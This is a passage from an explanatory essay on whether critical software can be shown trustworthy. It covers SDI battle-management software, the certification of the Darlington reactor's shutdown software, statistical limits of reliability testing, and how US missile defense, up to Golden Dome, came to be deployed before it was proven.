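The research program was supposed to find ways around such problems, but OTA found that little of the money was going to the hardest ones. As of June 1987, the SDI Organization had spent or committed about $276 million on battle management, including some contracts it expected to sign soon. About $78 million was for simulations and simulation technology, compared with $3.1 million for making hardware and software tolerate faults and $2.5 million for new software engineering methods. These figures exclude other agencies'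 contributions to joint projects, but they still weaken SDI officials' 1985 defense that the program existed to find better ways of writing software.

OTA did not rule out deploying a shield. It left the president and Congress to decide whether the risk was acceptable, with "no good technical answers" about dependability. They might choose to trust software that had passed every peacetime test, reasoning that its purpose was to deter an attack. If deterrence held, nobody would learn whether the software would have worked.

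### The supporters' objections

SDI officials told OTA that the software problems were manageable and adequate testing would be possible. They pointed out that the military had already deployed the Minuteman missile and the Navy's Aegis ship defense without complete system tests. Frederick Brooks, a leading software engineer, told a Senate subcommittee that he saw no reason why engineers could not build the software with existing methods. But he was talking about whether it could be built. In a book that OTA also quotes, he wrote that the first version of a large new system is usually "barely usable" and advised managers to plan to throw it away. This would be a problem for missile defense, because an enemy might attack while the first version was still in orbit.

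The Heritage Foundation, a conservative research institute, published the fullest rebuttal a year later, in *Meeting the Challenge of SDI Battle Management* (1989). It objected that the critics had evaluated no actual design and had mostly assumed a single centralized program. It pointed to Brilliant Pebbles, a newer proposal for thousands of small orbiting interceptors, each with its own computer and able to work almost alone. Critics had spoken of 100 million lines of code, while private estimates for Brilliant Pebbles were about 700,000. A smaller program split among many computers would be easier to test, and a local fault would be less likely to disable the whole system.

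These points answer some of the worries about size and central control. But OTA had examined the decentralized design in the Eastport proposal and found its benefits impossible to quantify. The foundation relied on the 20 percent figure that OTA had been unable to check. And thousands of interceptors running the same program could all misjudge the same decoy.

The Heritage Foundation also cited a September 1986 SDI experiment that tracked a rocket in space and destroyed it by collision. Programmers wrote about a million lines of code for it in six months, and the software worked perfectly the first time. This is evidence against the idea that large programs always fail on first use. But the software had to handle only one rocket, and no enemy was trying to deceive it.

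On simulation, the Heritage Foundation argued that a good simulator would test the computer realistically because a computer cannot distinguish a real attack from a simulated one. The premise is true, but it does not show that a simulation would resemble a real attack. The foundation's charge of a "double standard" was stronger, because nobody had tested the offensive missiles at full scale either, a comparison OTA had also made. Whether the defense and the missiles should meet the same standard depends on whether the defense is meant to replace the missiles or only to support them.

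The foundation concluded that the critics had "failed to make a convincing case" that the problems were insurmountable. That put the burden of proof on the critics, much as McCarthy had done. But OTA had claimed that nobody could establish beforehand whether the builders had overcome the problems, not that the problems were insurmountable. The foundation answered OTA's claim mainly by expressing confidence in simulation.

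OTA reported that some software developers were unsure whether the system was feasible and suggested a conditional attempt. The government would state exactly what the shield was for, begin with the kinds of defense that engineers understood best, and run realistic tests at each stage before moving to the next. If the builders could not show that the system was trustworthy, the government would abandon the attempt. This would keep the burden of proof on the builders throughout, but maintaining other options in case they failed might be expensive. Officials would also have to decide what evidence of trustworthiness was enough when no peacetime test could reproduce the war, and be willing to stop after years of spending.

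## 1987 to 1993: what testing can prove, and how a reactor's software was licensed

While the Office of Technology Assessment was studying SDI, the Atomic Energy Control Board, which licensed Canada's nuclear power stations, was refusing to let Ontario Hydro, the province's electricity company, use safety software until the company gave it good reason to trust that software. In 1987 the board told the company that problems with the shutdown software at the new Darlington station could delay the operating license, and it hired Parnas as an adviser. The software was tiny compared with what SDI would need and had a well-understood job, but the argument over it lasted until February 1990.

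### A finished program that nobody could review

Each of Darlington's four reactors had two independent shutdown systems, one that dropped neutron-absorbing rods into the core and one that injected a neutron-absorbing liquid. Darlington was the first Canadian station to rely on software alone for the decision to shut down a reactor. Craigen, Gerhart and Ralston interviewed people on both sides of the dispute for *An International Survey of Industrial Applications of Formal Methods* (1993). The engineers had expected software to be cheaper than hardware, easier to change late in the project and better at detecting failed equipment. They hoped to save about C$1 million.

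The regulator said in June 1982 that it had no objection in principle, as long as the system stayed as simple as earlier designs. But the two sides had not agreed on a test for judging the finished programs. Auditors found in 1985 that the developers were not always following their own plan and had started writing code before issuing the specification. By March 1987 the regulator's reviewers could not tell from the documents whether the software met its requirements.

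That autumn, Parnas reported that the software was not good enough for a safety system and should be restructured. Ontario Hydro held a meeting in December to correct his "misconceptions" about the design. The regulator then asked for other opinions. Harlan Mills, another well-known software engineer, confirmed Parnas's findings, and nuclear software experts in four countries advised that there might be a serious problem. In November 1988, Ontario Hydro's internal review concluded that the software did not meet its original design standards.

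Ontario Hydro and AECL, the state-owned company that had developed the systems, still refused to rewrite the code because it had a good test record, nobody had found a safety-related fault in it, and a rewrite might introduce new faults. In effect, they were asking the Canadian regulator to show that the software was dangerous, much as McCarthy had asked critics of SDI to show that it could not work. But the regulator only had to say that it could not tell whether the software was dangerous, and the reactors stayed off without a license.

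In January 1989 Parnas proposed a detailed inspection of the existing code, and the parties agreed on a procedure by May. The builders would have to show that the code matched its specification and did nothing else. If they succeeded, the regulator would no longer treat the software as an obstacle to the license. This gave the builders a standard of proof seven years after the regulator had accepted the idea of using software.

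### Three teams and a walkthrough

The first team, at AECL, rewrote the requirements as precise tables. Suppose an English specification tells programmers to shut the reactor down when the pressure exceeds its limit. They still have to guess what the program should do when the pressure is exactly at the limit, or when a broken sensor reports an impossible value. A much simplified table would settle both points:

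| Pressure reading | Required output |
|---|---|
| Possible, and below the limit | Keep running |
| Possible, and at or above the limit | Shut down |
| Impossible | Shut down |

*Lessons Learned from a Successful Implementation of Formal Methods* (Wassyng and Lawford, 2003) gives two rules for the tables in a later version of the software. No two conditions in a table may be true at once, and together the conditions must cover every case. A reader can check a table against both rules without looking at the code.

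The second team worked in the opposite direction, starting from the finished code. For each routine, they wrote a "program function table" that related its inputs to its outputs and left out the steps in between, so a reader could see what the routine did without following how it did it.

A third team, independent of the second, compared the two sets of tables. If the code in the example shut the reactor down only when the pressure was greater than the limit, its table would show the reactor still running when the pressure was exactly at the limit, and the team would find the difference. The team had to work out whether each mathematical difference changed the system's behavior. Ontario Hydro's safety division then dealt with the discrepancies, and programmers changed the code only for safety reasons.

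*Software Certification Experience in the Canadian Nuclear Industry* (Wassyng, Lawford and Maibaum, 2011) describes the last step as a walkthrough in which the builders presented their results to the regulator and an independent consultant moderated. Richard Taylor, who checked the material for the regulator, redid many of the proofs and asked questions wherever his results differed.

The companies did most of the work because they carried the burden of proof and had many more staff than the regulator. They worked by hand, using spreadsheets to lay out the tables. At the busiest point, 25 to 30 people were involved. Alan Wassyng, a contractor, came for six weeks and stayed for nearly ten months. In the slides *Parnas Tables*, Kelly, a retired participant, describes a routine with 34 executable lines whose tables filled about 21 pages. For each shutdown system, the specifications, code and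 proofs filled 25 three-inch binders.

### The license and its conditions

The inspection of the first shutdown system began in August 1989 and finished in November, when the regulator allowed a reactor to run at low power. The inspection of the second system began in January 1990, and the regulator issued a full-power license in February.

The participants disagreed about what this work had found. Parnas said the review caught a major error that earlier tests and reviews had missed, and traced it to an ambiguity in the documentation. Ontario Hydro and AECL said nobody had found a safety-related problem, and Taylor agreed there had been no safety-critical one. Ontario Hydro had also commissioned a separate analysis from the software safety researcher Nancy Leveson to find ways the code could cause a hazard. It found none, but it led to 42 changes that the company thought made the system safer.

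The cost is also uncertain. According to Craigen and colleagues, verification took about 35 person-years and a quarter of the shutdown computers' C$16 million cost. Kelly puts it at more than $18 million and says over $30 million went into the exercise "with no increase in safety". The delay probably cost more than the inspection. Ontario Hydro was paying about C$20 million a month in interest, and Craigen and colleagues estimate that the software delayed the license by at least two or three months and perhaps as much as a year. At that rate, the delay would have cost between C$40 million and C$240 million, although Parnas pointed out that the station also had trouble with vibration and bearings.

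Kelly's complaint about safety may be right. If the software was sound from the start, the inspection did little to make it safer. But the regulator had no good way of knowing that before the inspection, and the license depended on knowing it. Kelly makes a similar point in the slides: "Correctness is not enough. You must demonstrate correctness."

The regulator wrote that the shutdown software was "acceptable for the present" but unsuitable in the longer term. Under the license's conditions, Ontario Hydro had to redesign the software after the parties had agreed on a standard, and could not change it until then. The inspectors had studied one exact version, and its design was so hard to follow that they might have had to repeat the whole inspection to judge the effect of a change.

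For the redesign, engineers listed the changes they expected and confined each one to a single module. They also checked the requirements, the design and the code in stages, which was easier than comparing finished code with the requirements. The regulator no longer had to review all the software. It chose a part to examine closely after the work was finished, so the developers could not know beforehand which part would be inspected.

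### Why this worked for a shutdown program

In 1985 Parnas wrote that researchers were far from being able to verify even small software systems by mathematical proof. Four years later he recommended a mathematical inspection of about 20,000 lines of Fortran and Pascal, plus 6,000 lines of assembler (code written close to the machine's own instructions). The program was short enough for people to read all of it, and the teams did not attempt a fully formal proof. If the effort grew only in proportion to length, inspecting 10 million lines for SDI would have taken about 13,500 person-years.

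The software also had a known task. It read instruments and compared the values with limits to determine whether to stop the reactor. Nuclear engineers knew the physics and had a working hardware shutdown system at another station to copy, so they could judge whether the requirements tables were right. Nobody could write comparable tables for SDI, because the correct response depended on decoys and tactics that the enemy would choose.

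When it was unclear whether the reactor was safe, the shutdown software could usually stop it, and the plant would lose electricity production. A missile shield had no equivalent safe response. Each reactor also had a second shutdown system, running different programs on different computers, and each system had to be unavailable less than one-thousandth of the time. That requirement is strict by the standards of ordinary software but modest compared with those for airliners or a missile shield.

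Kelly objected that the inspection did not address timing, the accuracy of the arithmetic, or the compiler, which translates the code into machine instructions. The regulator therefore also relied on tests, which run the whole program on real hardware.

### Reliability and trustworthiness

Parnas, van Schouwen and Kwan (1990), in *Evaluation of safety-critical software*, distinguished reliability from trustworthiness. A program's reliability is the probability that it will work without failing for a stated period of use. A program is trustworthy if the probability that it contains a catastrophic flaw is low enough. Van Schouwen, a graduate student of Parnas's, also worked on Darlington.

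A program with many minor errors in its displays may be unreliable but trustworthy. Another may run for decades without trouble and still contain a flaw that would cause a disaster under one rare combination of inputs. In a study of large IBM systems, about a third of the faults would each appear only about once in 5,000 years of running. Such a fault hardly affects reliability in ordinary use, but an enemy who discovers it and can produce the right inputs could trigger it on the first day of a war.

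Bertolino and Strigini (1998), in *Assessing the risk due to software faults*, connect a similar pair of ideas in one formula. Let P be the probability that a program has no faults of the kind that matter. If it does have one, let f be its probability of failing each time someone uses it. The probability that it survives T independent uses is then:

P + (1 − P)(1 − f)^T

If P is 90 percent, the program has at least a 90 percent chance of never failing, however often people use it. If P is zero, everything depends on f and T. Bertolino and Strigini worked out the chance of a lifetime without failures for three kinds of system, assuming that P is zero:

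| System and number of uses | f = 1 in 1,000 | f = 1 in 10 million | f = 1 in 1 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reactor protection system, 60 demands | 94% | over 99.99% | over 99.99% |
| One type of airliner, 3.6 million flights | about 0 | 70% | 99.6% |
| One type of car, 3 billion trips | about 0 | about 0 | 5% |

The reactor's protection system has to meet a fairly modest reliability standard because it is needed only about twice a year. An airliner has to meet a far stricter one because even a tiny chance of failure on each flight adds up over millions of flights.

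### What a clean run is worth

The best result testers can hope for is no failures. In *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, Littlewood and Strigini (1993) calculated how much confidence that result justifies.

They assumed that failures arrive at random, at a steady average rate of λ per hour. The chance of running for t hours without a failure is then e^(−λt). Nobody knows λ, so they imagined an observer with no prior knowledge who gives every possible rate the same weight. After the program runs for t₀ hours without failing, the observer applies Bayes' theorem, the standard rule for revising probabilities in the light of evidence. The observer multiplies the weight on each rate by e^(−λt₀), the chance that a program with that rate would run that long without failing. High rates lose almost all their weight. Once the observer has scaled the weights to add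 up to 1, the weight on each rate is t₀e^(−λt₀).

To predict the next t hours, the observer averages e^(−λt) over all the possible rates, using these new weights:

∫₀^∞ e^(−λt) · t₀e^(−λt₀) dλ = t₀/(t₀ + t)

After 1,000 hours without a failure, the chance of another 1,000 is therefore 1,000/2,000, or one half. The chance of another 10,000 is about 9 percent. An observer can be 99 percent sure of only about another 10 hours.

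Testing falls far short of what airliners need. Aviation authorities require catastrophic failures to be rarer than one in a billion hours of flight, although the official figure excludes software faults. Even at that limit, a single system in a fleet of 1,000 aircraft flying for 30 years would have about a one in ten chance of causing at least one catastrophe. The formula requires a billion hours of testing without a failure, or about 114,000 years, to give an even chance that the system will survive another billion hours.

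The weak point of the derivation is the way it represents ignorance. It assumes that a program is as likely to fail a million times an hour as once a year, which Littlewood and Strigini admit is unrealistic. They also considered an observer with real prior beliefs. In one of their examples, the software needs an even chance of surviving a million hours, but the testers have time for only 1,000. For a test without failures to raise the observer's estimate of that chance to 50 percent, the estimate must be 46 percent before the test, so nearly all of the observer's confidence comes from somewhere other than the test.

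A simpler rule needs no prior beliefs. If testers run n independent trials that represent real use, and the true probability of failure per trial is p, the chance of seeing no failures is (1 − p)^n. This chance falls to 5 percent when p is about 3/n. Testers who see no failures can therefore say with 95 percent confidence that the failure rate is no higher than about 3/n, meaning that a higher rate would have produced no failures less than 5 percent of the time. The rule doesn't depend on what is inside the system, so it applies equally to a valve, a program or an AI model.

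For the signal controller with a limit of one dangerous failure in 10,000 operations, 1,000 clean trials show only that the rate is below about 3 in 1,000, which is 30 times the limit. The supplier would need about 30,000 clean trials to show that the controller meets the limit. *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability* (Littlewood, 2000) uses a stricter 99 percent confidence level, which requires about 4,600 clean trials to support a rate of one in 1,000 and 46,000 to support one in 10,000. Engineers ran a test on the scale of the larger figure for the protection software at Sizewell B, a British nuclear power station. They could do this because they could simulate reactor emergencies one after another instead of waiting for real ones.

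The trials have to resemble real use, which was difficult to achieve when simulating attacks for SDI. Someone also has to check each result. When Parnas visited Darlington and asked to see the results of one test, he found a discrepancy. The staff who processed the results by hand were several months behind.

The count also has to start again after a repair, because a bad repair can introduce a new fault. Less cautious testers use "reliability growth models", which extend the trend in failures as programmers fix faults. Reliability usually improves more slowly as testing continues, because common faults turn up first. In one command and control system that Littlewood and Strigini examined, testers ran the program nearly 12 times as long to get from the 40th failure to the 130th, but the estimated average time between failures grew less than fourfold.

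### Butler and Finelli's calculation

Ricky Butler and George Finelli at NASA reached a similar conclusion in 1993 in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*. They considered a system that may fail at most once in a billion ten-hour missions, or about once every 10 billion hours on average. They calculated that testers running one copy of the system should expect to wait more than 1.1 million years for a single failure. Running 10 copies at once would reduce the expected wait to about 114,000 years, and 10,000 copies would reduce it to 114 years. Few projects could afford more than 10 copies, and testers would need to see more than one failure to measure the rate well.

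They also tried a growth model on data from six experimental programs. In the first, removing six bugs cut the probability of failure per input from 98 percent to less than 0.1 percent. If this steep improvement continued, programmers would have to remove 23 bugs to meet the target, and finding the last one would take about 340,000 years. Across the six programs, that time ranged from 45,000 to 680,000 years.

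Butler and Finelli did find an exception: testing is much easier when a system receives new inputs rarely but testers can run each one quickly. Their example required about 1.1 million years of testing when the system received ten inputs per second and testers could run them no faster than in real operation. If the system received one input a month and testers could still run each in a tenth of a second, 16 days would be enough. They did not expect this to help with aircraft controls, which must process a constant stream of inputs.

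### Adding other kinds of evidence

Engineers usually know more about a program than its test results. Littlewood and Strigini examined several other kinds of evidence and thought each could add something, but not enough.

A company's record is one source of evidence. If its methods have produced n successful programs out of n, and the observer began with no opinion about the methods, the probability that the next one succeeds is (n + 1)/(n + 2). Ten successes out of ten give about 92 percent, which is encouraging but leaves a one in twelve chance that the new program falls short. The calculation also assumes that the new program resembles the old ones, and nobody has a good measure of how similar two programs are.

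Mathematical proof does not remove the need for statistics, because people and proof-checking programs make mistakes, and a flawed proof can't be used to estimate how often the software will fail. Even if the proof is correct, the specification may be wrong, as Parnas pointed out. Littlewood and Strigini thought proofs might one day give nearly complete assurance for small, well-understood problems, but in 1993 they did not think any problem yet qualified.

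Another approach is to have separate teams write different versions of the same program and use the majority output. Suppose each of three versions fails once in a million runs. If their failures are independent, at least two will fail together only about three times in a trillion runs. Butler and Finelli showed how much the system's reliability depends on that independence. When the program runs once a second, the chance of a system failure in an hour is about one in 100 million if the versions fail independently, but could be as high as about one in 100 if they don't.

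John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested the assumption that different versions of a program fail independently by running 27 versions on a million inputs. The versions failed together far more often than independence would predict. Programmers tend to make similar mistakes, and some inputs are difficult for everyone. Better results in other experiments would not prove independence for the most critical systems. Butler and Finelli gave the example of versions that each fail about once in 100,000 hours but fail together once in 10 million hours. Testers could run them for 100 years, see no joint failure and conclude that the system was hundreds of times more reliable than it really was.

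Several kinds of evidence are better than one, but the gain is smaller than it seems. If a company has a good record, an observer can start with moderate confidence, and a long test without failures increases it, but not nearly to the billion-hour level. Littlewood and Strigini added that nobody had a rigorous way to combine such different evidence, so people mostly relied on informal judgment.

### When nobody can demonstrate the number

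Regulators let some aircraft fly without a billion hours of evidence for their software. The aviation guidelines of the time acknowledged that no available method could estimate the probability of software errors with enough confidence, so they set no numerical requirement and instead asked developers to follow good practice and document it. Littlewood and Strigini objected that a very low failure rate was still needed, and that certifiers had replaced the missing proof with weaker evidence. A committee of the US National Academies later called extraordinary claims of this kind "unsubstantiated, and perhaps irresponsible". It held that software was "guilty until proven innocent" and put the burden of proof on the developer.

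British nuclear guidelines never allowed engineers to claim that safety software would fail less often than once in 10,000 demands, so a plant that needed better protection also needed a separate safety mechanism. At Sizewell B, experts decided that the evidence supported a claim of only one failure in 1,000 demands, ten times worse than the original requirement. A reassessment of the plant's safety case, the structured argument that it was safe enough to run, showed that this rate was acceptable.

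Sizewell B also had a much simpler hard-wired backup behind its 100,000 lines of software. Littlewood showed how such a design can support a stronger claim than testing alone. Suppose the main system fails once in 10,000 demands, and there is a one in 100 chance that the backup has any flaw. Assume cautiously that a flawed backup always fails when the main system does. If a flaw in the backup is independent of failures in the main system, the chance that both fail on a given demand is one in a million. Independence is more plausible here than between two complex programs, because the claim about the backup is that it is simple enough to be perfect.

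Butler and Finelli saw two choices for the most critical systems, either to accept a lower reliability requirement or to stop trying to measure reliability by experiment. "Neither option is very appealing," they wrote. A NASA web page under Butler's supervision adopted the second and recommended formal methods, the mathematical techniques for specifying and checking software, as the most rigorous available. This policy is reasonable but rests on judgment, because Butler and Finelli had themselves argued that no experiment could show which method produced the most reliable software at these levels.

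Such judgments have sometimes been right. Littlewood noted in 2000 that the service records of recent airliners supported the claims engineers had made before the aircraft flew. But equally competent engineers had approved the guidance system of the Ariane 5 rocket, which failed on its first flight in 1996. Its flaw was certain to cause the loss of the mission, so, as Bertolino and Strigini point out, a single realistic test would have exposed it.

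## 1985 to 2026: how missile defense came to be deployed before it was proven

Canada's nuclear regulator could keep the Darlington reactors off until Ontario Hydro justified its software, but no outside body had that power over American missile defense. Presidents decided whether to deploy it, under rules that they or Congress could change. In 1985 the government's rule was to prove a defense before deploying it, but by the end of 2002 it had reversed that order.

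### The Nitze criteria and the decision planned for 1993

In a speech in Philadelphia in February 1985, Paul Nitze set out two criteria for missile defense. A defense had to be able to survive an attack, and extending it had to cost less than overcoming it. A vulnerable defense would tempt an enemy to destroy it before launching missiles. Nitze said that the United States would not deploy technologies that failed to meet these criteria. Reagan made the criteria official policy that May, and Congress put them into law later in the year.

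Public Law 99-145 put the burden of proof on those who wanted a missile shield. No part of the system could be deployed unless the president certified to Congress that it met both criteria and Congress authorized the money in a separate act. To meet the survival criterion, the system had to be able to stay effective enough during a war to fulfill its mission.

The certification requirement was a real obstacle, but the president would be judging his own program. The law did not specify what tests or other evidence he needed, or what probability of failure was acceptable, so he could have certified a shield based on simulations alone. Congress repealed the requirement in 1996, before any president had certified a system under it.

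The president was due to decide in 1993 whether to deploy a first phase, designed to stop only part of a Soviet attack. *Stable Design and Adequate Testing Must Precede Decision to Deploy* (GAO, 1990), a report by Congress's audit agency, the General Accounting Office, examined what evidence he would have. The SDI Organization had planned to run the whole system together in real time before the decision, with prototype hardware, actual software and human operators. By 1990 it had dropped this test from the schedule and planned to use a simulator instead, with software models in place of the sensors and weapons. But its engineers did not expect to settle the detailed requirements until 1994 or 1995, so the models would represent equipment that nobody had fully specified.

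In January 1990, after running most of its system tests, the SDI Organization added Brilliant Pebbles, a scheme for thousands of small interceptors, to the design. GAO expected that engineers would have to repeat many of those tests. The Pentagon board that was supposed to review the program every year had canceled its 1989 review, so it had examined neither the new design nor the reduced testing.

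SDI officials said they could still support a decision in 1993, though at greater risk. GAO replied that the officials might be able to justify delaying or canceling the first phase, but not deploying it. This follows from the default that a lack of evidence was enough reason to wait. GAO advised Congress not to fund full-scale development of any part until the design was stable and the SDI Organization had tested the whole system.

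The 1993 decision was never made. President George H. W. Bush redirected the program toward defending against smaller attacks in 1991, the Soviet Union dissolved at the end of that year, and the Clinton administration replaced the SDI Organization in 1993.

### Clinton's deferral in 2000

By the late 1990s the main worry was an attack by a country such as North Korea with a few missiles. North Korea had fired a three-stage rocket over Japan in August 1998. In the National Missile Defense Act of 1999, Congress committed the United States to deploying an effective national missile defense "as soon as is technologically possible". Deployment was now expected, but someone still had to decide when the technology was ready.

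President Bill Clinton kept that decision for himself and said he would consider the threat, the cost, the state of the technology and the effect on arms control. The claim, more modest than Reagan's, was that ground-based interceptors could protect all 50 states from a small attack. Each interceptor would carry a "kill vehicle" that would separate from its rocket in space and steer itself into the warhead.

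The Pentagon had attempted three intercepts by the time Clinton had to decide whether to deploy the system. The first succeeded in October 1999, and the next two failed in January and July 2000, for different reasons. In August, Philip Coyle, who led the Pentagon's independent test office, reported that nobody had yet shown the system could be effective under realistic combat conditions.

In a speech at Georgetown University on 1 September 2000, Clinton said he did not have enough confidence in the technology or in the operation of the whole system to deploy it. He also mentioned unanswered questions about countermeasures. He left the deployment decision to his successor and let development and testing continue.

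Clinton treated doubt as a reason to wait, as GAO had in 1990. But he also said that if the next president went ahead the following year, the system could still be ready at about the same time. His decision therefore doesn't show what he would have done if he had expected a missile attack before the tests could be finished.

### Bush's order to deploy in 2002

President George W. Bush made the opposite decision about much the same technology. In December 2001 he announced that the United States would leave the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, which barred a nationwide defense and restricted testing. On 2 January 2002 his defense secretary, Donald Rumsfeld, turned the SDI Organization's successor into the Missile Defense Agency and exempted it from the Pentagon's usual rules for requirements and acquisition.

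Under those rules, military users first state what a weapon must do, and officials review the weapon at set stages before it moves on. Independent testers report on its performance before full production. The new agency could instead build what the technology allowed, field it and improve it later. Without a fixed requirement, the system had no set level of performance that it could fail to reach.

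Bush announced on 17 December 2002 that the United States would begin fielding missile defenses in 2004, including up to 20 ground-based interceptors in Alaska and California. Six days earlier, an intercept test had failed because the kill vehicle did not separate from its rocket.

Officials gave several reasons for going ahead. They thought hostile states might acquire long-range missiles with little warning, and that a limited defense was better than none. Rumsfeld argued that the military would learn by putting equipment in place and using it, as it had with the Predator drone. Officials also said they needed interceptors and radars at realistic sites to run realistic tests.

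The administration had to prove a still weaker claim, that the defense was worth having while engineers improved it, and not that it would work reliably. Bush and Rumsfeld judged the claim, and building would now continue unless someone gave them a reason to stop. The test office could criticize the system but could not prevent its deployment.

This standard is reasonable for a modest purpose. A country that already deters an attack loses little by adding an unreliable defense, as long as the money has no better use and nobody takes greater risks because of it. The Office of Technology Assessment had accepted something similar in 1988 for an early system with little effect on the strategic balance. The argument would not justify giving up deterrence, or threatening North Korea in the belief that its missiles could not get through.

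Early results gave less support to the argument from learning. Crews put the first interceptor into its silo in Alaska in July 2004. In the next two intercept tests, in December 2004 and February 2005, the interceptor failed to launch. The agency ran both tests from a Pacific atoll, so it did not need interceptors on duty in Alaska to find these faults. The design it had fielded did not hit a target until September 2006.

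### The record of the ground-based system

After a successful test in May 2017, the Missile Defense Agency counted 10 intercepts in 18 attempts since 1999. It announced two more successes, in March 2019 and December 2023, bringing the total to 12 in 20 if the 2019 test, which fired two interceptors at one target, counts as one attempt. The system succeeded in five of eight attempts before Bush's order, when it used prototype equipment, and in seven of 12 afterward.

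Even if the twenty tests had been independent trials of a single design, which they were not, the true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 36 to 81 percent. Commanders can compensate by firing several interceptors at each warhead. If each interceptor has a 60 percent chance of hitting and failures are independent, four have about a 97 percent chance of at least one hit. At 36 percent each, the chance is about 83 percent. But if a decoy fools all four kill vehicles in the same way, the extra interceptors add little.

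The tests were also easier than an attack would be. Crews expected the target and knew roughly where it would come from. They never faced several long-range missiles at once, and the decoys were simple. The agency did not try to intercept a target with the range of an intercontinental missile until May 2017, almost 13 years after the first interceptor was deployed. In the mid-2010s the Pentagon's test office judged that the system had only a limited ability to stop small numbers of simple missiles from North Korea or Iran.

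Two tests failed in 2010 and a third in July 2013. Both 2010 failures involved a newer kill vehicle that the agency had already begun to field but that did not hit a target until June 2014. Congress ordered the Pentagon to explain how it would fix the system. Air & Space Forces Magazine reports that the Pentagon's report came seven months late and, according to GAO, lacked the details Congress needed to judge it. Defense Daily's *GAO Finds DoD Report Offers Limited Insight Into GMD Testing Options* describes a similar complaint about another report, which was supposed to cover what the Pentagon would do if further tests did not show that it had fixed the December 2010 fault.

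The agency later tried to replace the kill vehicle with a redesigned one, but canceled the project after costs more than tripled. Defense Daily's *GAO Finds MDA Had Numerous Warnings About RKV Issues, Costs Tripled* reports GAO's finding that experts inside and outside the project had warned about its performance, and that the agency and its contractors had not adequately addressed the risks.

The government kept the system in service despite the failures. Engineers learned from them, and the last four intercept tests all succeeded. But under the 1985 rule, after each failure a president would have had to defend a decision to deploy. Because the interceptors were already on duty, critics instead had to argue for removing the country's only defense against long-range missiles.

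### Golden Dome

President Donald Trump revived Reagan's ambition in January 2025, when he ordered the Pentagon to design a defense against every kind of missile attack, including those by major powers. That May he promised that the system, by then called Golden Dome, would be ready before the end of his term and cost $175 billion.

Golden Dome's first stage will be much narrower than the full program. General Michael Guetlein, who runs the program, described two stages in September 2026, according to the Arms Control Association's *Golden Dome to Defend Against Decapitation, Rogue Attacks* (2026). The first, due in 2028, will connect existing defenses to stop attacks by rogue states and surprise strikes on national leaders. The second, due in 2035, will add new technologies. SDI's planners had also begun with a limited first phase and left the larger goal for later.

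By late 2026, a Pentagon official had said that Golden Dome's first stage would begin initial operation in the summer of 2028 (DefenseScoop, *CR not slowing Golden Dome progress, deputy director argues*, 2026). An earlier plan, described in the Bosnian newspaper Avaz's *Tramp za tri godine želi testirati protivraketni sistem Zlatna kupola*, scheduled the first flight test of sensors and interceptors as a single system for the end of 2028. If both dates hold, the first stage will enter service months before that test.

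The Pentagon has already begun smaller tests. In DefenseScoop's *Initial Golden Dome tests focused on C2, software* (2026), Lieutenant General Brian Gibson, the program's second in command, says that two large tests examined the software and new links between sensors and weapons. He wanted the tests to show where the system fails, and he planned bigger ones over the following year if Congress funded them. In November the deputy director, Marcia Holmes, said the command and control system had "passed with flying colors". But DefenseScoop notes that few details of the tests are available, and outsiders cannot judge how much a pass means without knowing what the system had to do.

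Collins (2026), testifying as director of the Missile Defense Agency, described a "schedule-based" strategy with tests at least once a quarter. The agency would combine flight, ground and cyber tests, and deliver new capabilities in phases as testing continued. This schedule is a clear improvement on that of the ground-based system, which went more than four years without an intercept test after March 2019. But testing more often does not settle what result, if any, would stop a delivery.

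The rule is stricter for space-based interceptors, the part of Golden Dome closest to SDI. Twelve companies are competing to build them. ExecutiveGov's *Space Force Plans 2027 Flight Demonstrations for Golden Dome's Orbital Interceptors* reports plans for flight tests from 2027, an attempt to destroy a missile in flight in 2029, and purchases from 2030. Companies that do badly can lose their place. The Russian news site The Insider's *SpaceX исключили из конкурса на разработку одного из ключевых компонентов системы ПРО*, citing Bloomberg, reports that the Pentagon dropped SpaceX and two other firms from the contest to write software for controlling the interceptors after poor results in component tests.

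Here the suppliers carry the burden of proof and have to produce evidence before the government buys. But destroying one missile in 2029 would be weak evidence that the interceptors could stop an attack with many missiles and unfamiliar decoys. Guetlein's own office will also decide whether the interceptors are feasible. He has said he will abandon them if they cost too much.

Outsiders have had trouble checking even the cost. Guetlein put it at $185 billion, while the Congressional Budget Office estimated $1.2 trillion over 20 years for a system that would fully carry out Trump's order. Guetlein objected that outside estimates did not reflect the actual design, but according to the Arms Control Association, the Pentagon had refused the budget office's requests for briefings on that design.

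### Combat experience and AI

Supporters of missile defense now have evidence that nobody had in 1985. Iran fired more than 100 ballistic missiles at Israel in one night in April 2024, along with drones and cruise missiles, and attacked again several times over the next two years. Collins told Congress that American battle management software had linked ships, radars and ground-based interceptors during these attacks, so they could engage missiles they could not have detected on their own. Engineers studied the results and sent updated software to ships.

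Parnas had argued that nobody could use SDI's software in a real war and then repair it. These regional defenses have been used in war and then repaired, so people have better reason to trust them than they had to trust any part of SDI. That record is weaker evidence about defense against a nuclear attack on the United States. Some of Iran's missiles got through in October 2024 and June 2025, but they carried conventional warheads and did not destroy a city. A larger power could also use decoys and tactics that the software had never been used against.

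Collins said that the Missile Defense Agency was also adding machine learning to the network of sensors and weapons to improve how the defense allocates its weapons, especially against large attacks that come in several waves. Assigning weapons to targets was a central job of SDI's battle management software. Aviation Week's *Golden Dome Czar Sees AI Role To Speed Up Decision-Making* also reports that senior officers see a key role for AI in command and control.

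In June 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced that a directed-energy weapon had autonomously found and destroyed several drones and cruise missiles. The Pentagon did not immediately release the location, the exact type of weapon or the number of targets, according to OKDIARIO's *The U.S. just ran the first test of its Golden Dome shield*.

Officials have not publicly explained which decisions they will leave to AI or how they will decide it is ready. Machine learning does not remove the problem of unknown specifications, because the training examples of a large nuclear attack would have to come from simulations.

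### Cuts to the independent test office

Congress created the office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation in 1983 so that someone other than a weapon's developers would report on whether it worked. The director must approve test plans and report results for programs above a set cost, which Golden Dome far exceeds.

In May 2025 Hegseth ordered the office to cut its staff from 94 to 46 and end its contractor support. He said an internal review had found redundant work and that the changes would save more than $300 million a year. Unnamed officials gave another reason in Military Times' *Behemoth Golden Dome may face lackluster scrutiny in Trump's Pentagon* (2025). They said the office had recently decided to oversee Golden Dome and that senior leaders feared this would slow the program and raise its cost. Both accounts could be partly true, but nobody has confirmed the officials'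 account on the record.

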